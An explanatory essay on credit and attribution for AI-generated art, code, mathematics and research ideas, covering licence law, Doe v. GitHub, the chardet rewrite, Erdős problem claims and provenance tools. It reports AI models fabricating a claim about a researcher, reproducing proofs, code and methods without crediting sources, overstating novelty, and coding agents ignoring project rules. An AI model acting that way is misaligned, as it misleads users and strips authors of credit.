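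Section 84 gives people a right against false attribution, which they do not have to assert and which lasts until 20 years after their death. It applies to people who issue copies of a work to the public or exhibit it. A forged signature on an AI-generated cartoon looks like a clear case of false attribution, but no British court appears to have decided whether a chatbot that gives the signed picture to one user has issued copies to the public or exhibited the work.

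American law is narrower. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 lets artists claim authorship of their work and stop others from using their names on works of visual art they did not create. But it limits "works of visual art" to paintings, drawings, prints and sculptures that exist as a single copy or in a signed and numbered edition of up to 200, and certain exhibition photographs. It excludes magazines and electronic publications. The Act would probably give Loper little help against a cartoon that exists only as a file. Loper might do better with the right of publicity, which Julia Angwin invokes against Grammarly.

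Section 84 is the more promising of the two for cartoonists because it is not limited to originals and small editions. Neither country's moral rights law requires anyone to credit an artist for a style, because the right to be named applies to a particular work.

### Does imitating a style call for credit?

The argument for credit is strongest when the prompt names an artist. The user has chosen whom to imitate and knows whose work made the result attractive. A style may take decades to develop, and researchers are already expected to acknowledge ideas as well as words. A credit might also lead viewers to the original paintings.

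On the other hand, artists have always learned by imitation, and few list their influences under every picture. Rutkowski does not have to credit each classical painter whose imagery he draws on. A generator's output may also reflect so many pictures that any short list of sources would be arbitrary.

Rutkowski's experience adds a practical objection, since putting his name beside imitations filled the search results with them. The wording of a credit therefore matters, and it can determine whether a picture deceives anyone. Fu and colleagues give the example of a painting of Jupiter and Ganymede that Anton Raphael Mengs made around 1755 as a homage to antiquity. It became a forgery when it was passed off as an ancient Roman fresco, and it deceived Johann Joachim Winckelmann, the leading art historian of the time.

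By the same reasoning, an honest caption would be "AI-generated, from a prompt naming Greg Rutkowski" rather than "by Greg Rutkowski". Labeling the picture only "AI-generated" would remove the false claim but leave out his influence. The fuller caption is the better default, but a simple search for his name would still find the picture, and artists who object to this should be able to have their names left out. If the prompt names no artist, a style score is too weak a reason to add one, because a wrong guess would create the error the credit was meant to prevent.

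## Code: lost authors and licence notices

Programmers who publish code can make credit a condition of using it, which artists can't do for a style. Code without a licence is under exclusive copyright by default, even if anyone can read it online. An open-source licence lets people use the code on certain terms. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, a US appeals court ruling about AI coding tools, Judge Miller (2026) names attribution as one of the most common terms. Under that term, anyone who passes on the code, or something derived from it, must include the licence with the author's name and copyright notice.

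### Permissive and copyleft licences

The permissive MIT License lets people change the code, sell it or build it into a closed-source product, as long as they include the copyright notice and licence text in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software".

The GNU General Public License (GPL) also requires notices. It adds a condition, known as copyleft, that anyone who distributes a program derived from the code must license that program under the GPL and provide its source code. The Lesser GPL (LGPL) is a less strict version used mainly for libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

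| | MIT | LGPL | GPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must copies keep the notices? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terms for a modified version | Any, including closed | Open, under the LGPL or GPL | Open, under the GPL |
| Terms for a larger program that uses the code | Any | Any, if users can swap in their own version of the library | Open, under the GPL |

Courts can enforce these terms. In *Katzer*, an American case from 2008, a company had copied model railway software without the authors' names. According to *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026), a study of copying between projects, the ruling established that violating an open-source licence is copyright infringement.

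### How a function loses its header

Suppose an imaginary programmer, Anna Lind, publishes this function:

```python
# Copyright (c) 2019 Anna Lind
# MIT License: see the LICENSE file for the full text
def frost_risk(temp, wind, cloud):
    base = 1 / (1 + 2.7 ** (temp - 1.3))
    calm = max(0, 1 - wind / 17)
    clear = 1 - 0.62 * cloud
    return round(base * calm * clear, 3)
```

Many people could write a function that estimates the risk of frost, but two people are very unlikely to choose 1.3, 17 and 0.62 independently.

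A user asks a model for such a function and receives everything from the third line down. The code works, but the user sees no sign that it has an author or a licence, and may unknowingly break Lind's terms by publishing it.

Asking for a single function makes this omission likely, because notices usually appear at the top of a file and the function comes from further down. The training data may also include copies of the function that had already lost their header. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* points out that copying between projects typically leaves no trace, and people were careless about credit long before coding models existed. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025), a review of research on licences, describes a survey about Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Almost half of the developers admitted copying code from the site without attribution, and about two-thirds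 did not know what licence the code had.

A model can also write a false header. Putting "Copyright (c) 2021 The FrostKit Authors" above Lind's function, for example, would be a wrong-author error. The header can also name the wrong licence. If the model labels MIT code as GPL, a company may avoid code it could have used. Labelling GPL code as MIT is worse, because the company may put the code in a closed product and infringe someone's copyright.

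### How often models copy code

LiCoEval, a benchmark that Weiwei Xu, Kai Gao, Hao He and Minghui Zhou presented in 2025, tested 14 models for both problems. It counted generated code as a copy only if it was "strikingly similar" to existing open-source code, meaning too similar to have plausibly been created independently. It then checked whether the model could give the correct licence.

Even for the best-performing models, 0.88% to 2.01% of the generated code was strikingly similar to existing code, or about 9 to 20 close copies per 1,000 functions. Most models failed to give accurate licence information, especially for copyleft code, where a mistake can do the user the most harm. These figures are a poor guide to how much today's models copy, because the models tested are now old and the standard of striking similarity excludes copies that a model has reworked.

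The programmers who sued GitHub give examples of its coding assistant, Copilot, reproducing their code "essentially verbatim". The examples show that such copying happens, but not how often, because the programmers picked them for a lawsuit.

Newer research tests coding agents, which edit a project's files and run its tests with little supervision. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) turned the developer documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules that a program can check, on matters such as style, testing and version control. Four models, each in two agent set-ups, worked on 500 tasks. The agents violated 43.1% of the rules that applied, even when their code worked. Nearly half of the violations happened during intermediate steps, so a reviewer who sees only the finished code could miss them.

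This suggests that agents will neglect requirements that don't affect whether the code runs, though it was not a test of licence compliance. Keeping a copyright notice is such a requirement, because the notice is a comment, which the computer ignores. `frost_risk` passes the same tests with or without Lind's name. An agent may find it even harder to respect her licence than a project's own rules, because her licence is in files outside the project. No published test appears to measure how often current agents copy licensed code without its notice.

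### Matching output against public code

Some coding tools compare a model's output with an index of public code before the user accepts it. GitHub's Copilot lets users choose whether to block a matching suggestion or see it with links to the matching projects and their licences.

A simple matcher breaks code into tokens, such as names, numbers and symbols, and looks for runs of tokens that also occur in the index. This line from Lind's function has 12 tokens:

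`calm = max(0, 1 - wind / 17)`

A matcher that uses runs of five would compare 12 − 5 + 1 = 8 overlapping runs. If the model renames `calm` to `still` and `wind` to `w`, five of the eight no longer match. The other three are fragments such as `max(0, 1`, which occur in many programs and so are weak evidence of who wrote the line. Longer runs are better evidence of copying but easier to break, because one new name anywhere in a run stops it from matching.

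The matcher can replace every name with the same placeholder so that renaming has no effect, but more unrelated functions will then look alike and cause more false alarms. Placeholders also don't help if the model restructures the code. It could write `(17 - wind) / 17` instead of `1 - wind / 17`, which gives the same result with different tokens, or fold the whole function into one line. A programmer who compared the two versions would still notice that both use 1.3, 17 and 0.62.

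Blocking exact matches could therefore leave users with slightly altered copies that have neither a header nor a warning. Showing users the match does more for attribution, although the matching project may have copied the function from Lind and removed her name. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool for finding the "likely origin" and licence of generated code. The origin is only likely because a match shows where the same code exists, and finding out where the model learned it requires tracing its training data.

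### Doe v. GitHub

In 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, two coding tools trained on public code from GitHub. After two rounds of dismissals and amendments, three claims were left. Two are for breach of contract, and the third, which went to appeal, is under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act forbids people to intentionally remove or alter copyright management information, such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. It also forbids them to distribute copies of a work that they know has had this information removed without permission. Statutory damages can reach $25,000 per violation, so a company whose tool has millions of users could owe a very large sum.

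Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim in 2024. According to *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, he ruled that section 1202(b) applies only to identical copies and that the programmers had not plausibly alleged that the tools produced any. Under that rule, the section would not cover a copy of Lind's function in which a tool had changed one variable name.

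The publishers' association STM, together with the Authors Guild and other groups, told the appeals court that nothing in the statute requires an identical copy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, supported the defendants and warned that AI development would be suppressed if any output resembling existing code could lead to a DMCA claim. Both concerns are reasonable, since a rule that requires identical copies is easy to evade, and a rule that covers loose similarity would expose people who wrote their own code to claims.

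The appeals court upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026, focusing on whether anyone had removed copyright information. Miller accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and could therefore bring the claim. But by the programmers' own account, Copilot and Codex create new works that never contained the copyright information. Someone who makes a new work without it "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything", in a passage quoted by Vaughan-Nichols (2026) in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*. The trade group CCIA acknowledges in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal.

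The ruling fits the word "remove". Under this reading, a person who pastes in Lind's function and deletes the header may violate section 1202(b), while a model that generates the same lines without the header may not. This result is odd, though, because Lind loses the same credit either way. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) welcomes the decision and argues that the programmers were trying to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. Mullin wrote it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case.

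The decision does not settle whether the output infringes copyright in the ordinary way. It also leaves open the allegation in the programmers' brief, *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* (2025), that the companies intentionally removed copyright information from the licensed code. This theory concerns what went into the models and could apply to a developer that strips out notices before training. The court declined to consider it because the programmers had not properly raised it, so a court could still consider it in another case.

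The contract claims were still before the district court in September, and no ruling appears to have been reported since. They matter more for attribution than the DMCA claim did. Duane O'Brien, head of the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that the court "did not decide whether the developers' open source licenses were honored".

Anthropic cited the ruling a day later in its defence against music publishers who make a similar claim about song lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*, 2026). But the ruling binds only courts in the western United States. On 4 December 2026, the appeals court that covers New York revived a suit by two publishers against OpenAI, after a lower court had found they had no standing to sue (McDermott, *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Courts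 there could still read section 1202(b) differently.

### The chardet rewrite

Copilot's users may copy code without realising it. The chardet dispute is about a deliberate attempt to replace licensed code with new code that does the same job.

Chardet is a Python library that guesses the character encoding of a text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, as a port of a Mozilla library. He withdrew from public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has handled every release since July 2012. Blanchard wanted chardet to join Python's standard library, but the LGPL was an obstacle. In March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, which he had rewritten with Anthropic's Claude, under the MIT License.

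Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to do this. In a statement quoted in *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), he calls the "complete rewrite" irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original. He contrasts it with a clean-room rewrite, in which one team describes what a program does and another, which has never seen the code, writes a new version. In his view, using a "fancy code generator" gives them no additional rights.

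Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to produce independent code. He said he had started in an empty repository, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, and reviewed every part of the result. He also ran JPlag, a plagiarism detector for code, which measured an average similarity of 0.04% to the old version, according to ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*.

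This defence has two problems. First, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Claude had accessed the old source code at one point, as Corbet reports, and Claude's training data almost certainly included earlier versions of chardet. Second, the similarity score is weaker evidence than it looks. JPlag ignores variable names, so the score is good evidence against a renamed copy, but a thoroughly restructured copy could go undetected. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. The two versions would look nothing alike, yet most people would agree that one derived from the other.

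Even so, Blanchard seems to have the better legal argument so far. Copyright protects the way a program is written, and exposure to the old code makes copying more likely but doesn't prove it. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, said in a comment reposted by Willison (2026) that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in 7.0.0. The best way to find some would be to look for arbitrary choices that the new code has no independent reason to share, like the 17 in Lind's function. No lawsuit appears to have been reported.

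Credit is separate from the licence. The new version kept chardet's name, repository and interface, so it inherited users who relied on the earlier versions. ShiftMag considers this the real mistake and says Blanchard should have started a separate project. A new name would have removed much of the confusion. Under the old name, the project should still acknowledge Pilgrim and the Mozilla developers, even if none of their code remains.

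If courts accept such rewrites, copyleft will be much harder to enforce. A company that dislikes the GPL could ask a model for a replacement instead of paying a team of programmers to write one. Authors who use the MIT licence could also lose credit, because a rewrite that isn't bound by the licence doesn't have to include their names.

### What an AI coauthor label records

Programmers usually save their work as a series of commits, each recording a set of changes with an author, a date and a short message. Some coding agents add a line to the message crediting the AI as a co-author, such as "Co-authored-by: Claude", which can help a reviewer decide what to check.

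A label naming an AI model as coauthor of a commit doesn't identify which lines the model wrote, what the user asked for, or whether anybody read the result. Users can delete the label or turn it off, so a commit without one may still contain generated code. The word "coauthor" is also misleading, because a model can't be held responsible for the code.

Most importantly, the label leaves out the people whose work the model drew on. If Claude reproduced `frost_risk` for a user, the commit could name Claude and the user as authors without mentioning Lind. The reproduced code would also need her copyright notice.

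*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) collected 455 rules about AI contributions from 102 open-source communities and tested whether four frontier models followed them. Compliance was low and uneven, and the agents opened the relevant rule file unprompted in only 3.5% of runs. That figure excludes AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the agents load automatically, so a project that wants AI use disclosed or licence notices kept should put the rule there.

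## Ideas and proofs presented without their source

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website that marks each problem as open or solved.

In October 2025, OpenAI staff began posting about GPT-5's work on open Erdős problems. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) describes how the claim grew. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, first praised the model's literature search, writing that it had "solved" problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then reported ten such problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation",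 because GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about. Weil's post disappeared, and the researchers admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder.

The model had credited the earlier work properly. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney describe their method in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). They gave GPT-5 a link to each open problem, or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution. It found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others, and they never saw it falsely claim to have found a correct reference. Only Weil's announcement left out the earlier authors. Bloom's site labels a problem "open" if he hasn't seen a solution, so a problem with that label may already have been solved.

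### Why a search misses an earlier idea

An uncredited idea is harder to trace than a reference because it has no title to look up, and whoever had it first may have used different words for a different purpose.

Problem 515, for instance, concerns an integral along a path. A 1984 paper on a broader class of functions answers it without mentioning Erdős or his question. Christian Pommerenke settled problem 1043 in 1961, in a side comment between two theorems that relied on his earlier paper in German. The comment was overlooked in a published review of the 1961 paper. Sawhney spent time on problem 490 as a graduate student before finding that Endre Szemerédi had solved it in 1976, in a paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify the problem.

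No number of failed searches can prove that an idea is new. Language models make an earlier source more likely to be found, because they can match a problem to a paper that shares none of its vocabulary. Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao now post failed AI searches on the site as evidence that a problem may really be open. But the same ability also means a model can restate an old idea in new words, and a user who doesn't know the source can't easily distinguish the answer from a discovery.

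### The 700 open problems

A team led by Google DeepMind encountered this difficulty in December 2025, when it ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on all 700 problems then open on Bloom's site. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's own checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally wrong. Of the other 63, 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. The remaining 13 correctly answered the intended question.

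The slowest part of the project was finding out whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended questions. The current version of the paper sorts the 13 like this:

| What happened | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia solved the problem, and nobody has found an earlier solution | 652, 1051 |
| Aletheia solved one part of the problem, and nobody has found an earlier solution to that part | 654, 1040 |
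| Aletheia produced a solution, and people later found an earlier one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

This makes four new solutions and nine existing ones. An earlier version counted five and eight because it classified the solution to problem 935 as new. After the paper came out, Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that the question was almost identical to part of problem 367. He had posted the same construction on that problem's page on 20 November, less than two weeks before Aletheia's run. Feng and colleagues reclassified the solution in February 2026. Their count of new solutions was once nine, and they attribute every reduction to problems with the literature, not to errors in the mathematics. They call their classification an upper bound on novelty, so the true number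 may be lower than four.

Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces knowledge from its training without attribution. They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure it had not taken its solutions directly from the earlier ones, but the logs can't show what the model learned during training.

They consider problem 1089 a very likely case. The problem is to find how many points in *d*-dimensional space are enough to guarantee *n* different distances between them. Aletheia proved that, for *n* of at least 2, the number grows like *d*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)! as *d* increases. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered this in a remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that Erdős had posed the question. Aletheia never opened their paper in its reasoning, but it mentioned the 1983 sequel many times, and the finished proof cites the sequel for one of its two bounds.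 A reader would therefore see a proper citation but not learn who first answered the question.

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that every step of a proof is valid, but it has no information about who came up with those steps first.

### New results and old techniques

AI systems have since solved major open problems, so these cases concern credit, not ability. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196, which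 people had failed to solve for 60 years, by a route they had not taken. In July, Claude Fable 5 produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions.

A new result can still draw on earlier work. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from a lecture by Tao. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it recombines known results and techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They add that it can take experts time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

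Nobody appears to have solved problems 401, 728 and 729 before GPT-5.2 Pro did. But Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who helped obtain the solutions, stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones, and they seem to draw on work by Carl Pomerance. A paper presenting these new results should still credit Pomerance for the approach.

### A proof that matched a published one

The GPT-5 science report contains a case in which two experts mistook an existing result for a new one. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years. It can be stated in terms of *n* points and several "test graphs", each joining some pairs of points with lines. A clique is a group of at least two points with every pair joined. The problem is to find how many test graphs it takes to ensure that every clique shares an odd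 number of lines with at least one of them.

Choosing test graphs at random shows that about *n* are enough. GPT-5 first gave several faulty arguments that this many were also necessary. In one reply, it said that one of the two researchers had asked the question on a website and received the answer *n*, but neither was true. When challenged, GPT-5 correctly proved that at least *n*/2, rounded down, are necessary. The researchers then found a construction showing that this number is also enough.

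The proof describes a group of points by *n* unknowns, each 0 or 1, so that each test graph gives an equation of degree 2. The classical Chevalley–Warning theorem guarantees that if the degrees of such equations add up to less than *n* and the equations have one solution, they have another. The empty group is always a solution, so with too few test graphs there must be a second one, and an extra equation ensures that it contains at least two points. This second group is a clique that the test graphs fail to catch.

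Guruswami and Gopalan then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same bound almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was exactly the same as his. They concluded that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source.

They are probably right, but the match doesn't prove it. The proof is short and uses a standard tool, so a second person could find it independently. GPT-5 also reached it only after several failures and derived weaker bounds on other attempts, which doesn't look like simple recitation. But when the researchers opened a fresh chat after learning of Alon's paper, GPT-5 Pro gave the right answer and cited his theorem by number. It may have searched the web, so this is weak evidence that the model had memorized the proof. It does show that the researchers could have avoided the mistake by also asking whether the model knew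 anything about the problem, as the new prompt did, when the original prompt asked for the answer.

### Recall, rediscovery and unconscious copying

An experiment by Bubeck in the same report provides much better evidence of independent work. He gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on optimisation and asked it to improve the main result. That version showed that a certain curve is convex for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the function's slope can change. The second version raised the limit to 1.75/*L*, the best possible. GPT-5 Pro proved a limit of 1.5/*L*, which is weaker than the published result, and its proof was quite different. The model had not searched the web, and the paper was too recent to be in its training data.

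Dates can also help rule out copying. Van Doorn posted his construction for problem 367 after the training data of Aletheia's underlying model ended, and the logs show that the agent didn't open the page. The agent can't have copied him, although both may have used techniques that specialists know well. Most results can't be tested this way because the earlier work is older than the model.

People also mistake remembered ideas for new ones, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. According to the usual explanation, summarised in *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), people work out where a memory came from by its details, such as the setting or the effort of thinking something through. When those details are faint, they rely on how familiar or fluent the thought feels. In an experiment by Landau and Marsh, participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying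 sentences the experimenter provided, and later misattributed much of the material.

Erdős posed Problem 333 in 1980, but its solution follows immediately from a theorem that he and Newman had published in 1977. He had lost track of his own result, and Barreto missed it too. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced GPT-5.2's solution as the first case of a language model resolving an Erdős problem by itself. Another user pointed out the 1977 paper within hours.

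The comparison with cryptomnesia is useful but incomplete. A person may later remember reading a paper, or find it in old notes. A language model has no comparable record of where an idea came from, although its developer may be able to search the training data. "Subconscious" is therefore a metaphor when applied to a model.

The earlier author deserves credit whether the later work came from recall, rediscovery or cryptomnesia. How much blame the user deserves depends mostly on how hard they looked for earlier work before claiming that the result was new.

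### Research proposals with borrowed methods

Mathematicians can often establish that two proofs are the same, but deciding whether two methods match in other fields takes more judgement. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language processing to look for copied methods in 50 AI-written research documents.

Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with a system that Chenglei Si and colleagues built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, reviewers had judged that system's proposals more novel than human ones. The other 14 were showcase examples, four from Si's team and ten from a system called The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier works.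 Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and asked the researchers who wrote the supposed sources to check these scores.

Source authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 documents, or 24%. The share rises to 36% if it includes six cases in which the researchers couldn't reach the source authors. One showcase proposal followed a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun step by step, but called their "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the earlier study had not noticed the similarity.

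The exact rate is uncertain. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, which may have encouraged them to find it, and let each expert choose three of five proposals. Source authors lowered six of the 18 scores they checked to 2 or 3, so a third of those accusations did not hold up. The source authors also had an interest in the outcome. Most importantly, the experts didn't examine human proposals in the same way. Researchers often reuse methods too, so without that comparison the study can't show that AI does so more.

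The confirmed cases are still convincing because anyone can compare the documents. But the copying may not have come from the model's memory, since the system first retrieved related papers and used them to generate ideas.

### Can software recognise an old idea?

The system that generated most of these proposals already had a novelty check. The check searched an academic index and used a model to compare each proposal with the ten closest papers, but it rejected only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and measured how often two models detected the copying.

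| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and an academic search tool | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models could usually recognise a copy when they were given the original too. The main difficulty was finding the original. Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 disguised papers that the researchers submitted.

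A newer tool, described in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), does far better under easier conditions. It splits each proposal into separate claims and compares each claim with earlier papers. It rejected 97% of 380 disguised papers, but only 1.5% of 400 ideas that had no match in the earlier papers and that researchers later published in part. The existing checks that caught the most copies also tended to reject the most new ideas.

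However, the tool had to find each disguised paper's source among at most 20 papers, not millions. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the tool would handle the search step, where the older checks failed.

Finding the source isn't always enough to correct the credit either. No exact replication of Gupta and Pruthi's study appears to exist, but Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RINI*, tested a closely related question. They had three newer models write proposals on topics where an earlier paper had already established the central idea, and gave the models that paper. Across 175 usable proposals, the models recognised that the paper was relevant in 137 but correctly credited it with the idea in only 61. In 71 proposals, the model claimed another feature as its contribution, and in 37 of these the same paper already contained that feature.

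Asking a model to revise a faulty proposal without the earlier paper fixed 11.7% of cases. Supplying the paper raised this to 39.1%, and also making the model first compare each claimed contribution with passages from the paper raised it to 72.2%. Du and colleagues chose topics where the idea was already taken, so their results don't indicate how often ordinary proposals have this problem.

### Whose idea was it, the user's or the AI's?

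Users can also lose track of what came from the model. Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people suggest solutions to everyday problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each person came up with 40 ideas of a few words, half of them with a chatbot, and then wrote a sentence about each, again using the chatbot for half. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. If they remembered working on a solution, they said whether the idea and the sentence were their own or came from working with AI.

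The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the chatbot supplied an idea and participants wrote it up, they were wrong about the idea more often than right. They still rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average.

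The experiment's design probably contributed to this result. Participants saw only the sentence, not the original idea, and many said they used the writing style as a clue. Someone who recognised their own style could easily assume the idea was theirs too. Researchers may also remember an idea they worked on for months better than a three-word answer to a set problem. But real collaboration with a chatbot is usually messier than in this experiment, where participants had to paste in the AI's text unchanged.

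In the weakest case in the table, which is also a common way to work, a chatbot suggests an approach and a researcher writes the paper. If the approach came from someone else's work and the chatbot didn't credit it, the researcher may later present it as their own in good faith. Journals sometimes ask authors to declare their use of AI long after the draft was written, and by then a saved chat log is better evidence than the author's memory.

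## Tools that record or trace where a work came from

A chat log shows how a text came about, if someone remembers to save it. Content Credentials and watermarks are automatic records that help people find out who or what made a file. A picture can carry a complete record of the generator that made it but no information about the painters whose work the generator learned from. Training-data tracing tools try to find the earlier works that a model's output depends on.

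### A signed record inside the file

Content Credentials are provenance records that follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, gives the example of someone taking a photograph with a compatible camera. The camera creates the record in four steps:

1. It writes statements about the photograph, called assertions, such as details of the camera and a thumbnail of the picture.
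2. It calculates a hash of the image data. This is a short string of characters that will almost certainly come out differently if anyone alters the data.
3. It lists the statements and the hash in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
4. It stores the statements, the claim and the signature in the image file.

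A viewer's software then checks the signature and calculates the hash again. If someone has painted a person out of the picture, the new hash won't match the recorded one. The software also checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list. A compatible photo editor adds a new signed record after each change and keeps the old ones, so the file contains a history of its edits.

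C2PA validation checks only whether the statements belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering. It doesn't establish that they are true, so if the signer names the wrong photographer from the start, the record will still pass.

The records are most useful when a publisher wants to prove that something is its own. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a British government trial of this use in October 2026.

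### Adding the creator's name

The signature on a provenance record usually belongs to the company that made the camera or software, according to Creator Assertions' draft standard *Identity Assertion* (2024). A valid record therefore links a picture to a tool rather than to a person. The standard also lets a named person record their role in making the work and prove that they control a digital identity.

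A bookshop or streaming service could ask for proof of identity before adding a work to a known person's profile. The false books under Jane Friedman's name and the false album under Emily Portman's would then have been harder to sell. But proving who you are does not prove that you made something. A thief can sign a copied drawing with their own real name, and if the artist never signed the original, the copy will be better documented than the original.

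Recording names can also put people at risk. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs her production software. She later wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the provenance record could expose her. C2PA strongly encourages developers to let creators control what the record includes. Leaving names out by default seems right, but viewers then can't use the record to find out who made the file.

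### Missing and false records

A provenance record stored as metadata is easy to lose because it sits alongside the image data. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) write in *SynthID-Image* that metadata is "often stripped accidentally" and is trivial to remove deliberately. A screenshot, for example, creates a new file without the original's record.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online repository. A program can find that copy using either an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint calculated from the picture's visible content. A fingerprint still matches after changes that would alter a hash, but two nearly identical pictures could share one, so a search could return the record of the wrong picture.

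Social media platforms strongly influence whether records reach viewers. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Membership is weak evidence that a platform preserves records. A direct test would be to upload a signed picture, check what viewers see, then download the picture and check whether the record is still there and valid.

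False records are presumably less common in everyday use than missing ones, because they take some effort to make. A forger could steal a signing key or exploit a flaw in a camera's software. C2PA revised its specification in September 2024 to address all publicly disclosed security vulnerabilities. Certificate issuers can also revoke a compromised signer's credentials, and trusted time stamps let a validator check whether a signature predates the revocation. These measures don't stop someone from using a compatible camera to photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, because the camera's signature on that photograph will be valid.

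### Watermarks in pictures

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, so removing the metadata leaves it in place. Google's SynthID-Image uses two neural networks. After a generator produces a picture, the encoder makes small changes that people shouldn't notice. The decoder estimates whether a picture contains those changes, without needing the original picture or the prompt. The watermark can also carry a short message, which helps Google serve different models and users.

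Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. The system adds the watermark to finished images, so it can work with any generator. A stronger watermark survives more cropping and compression but is more likely to spoil the image.

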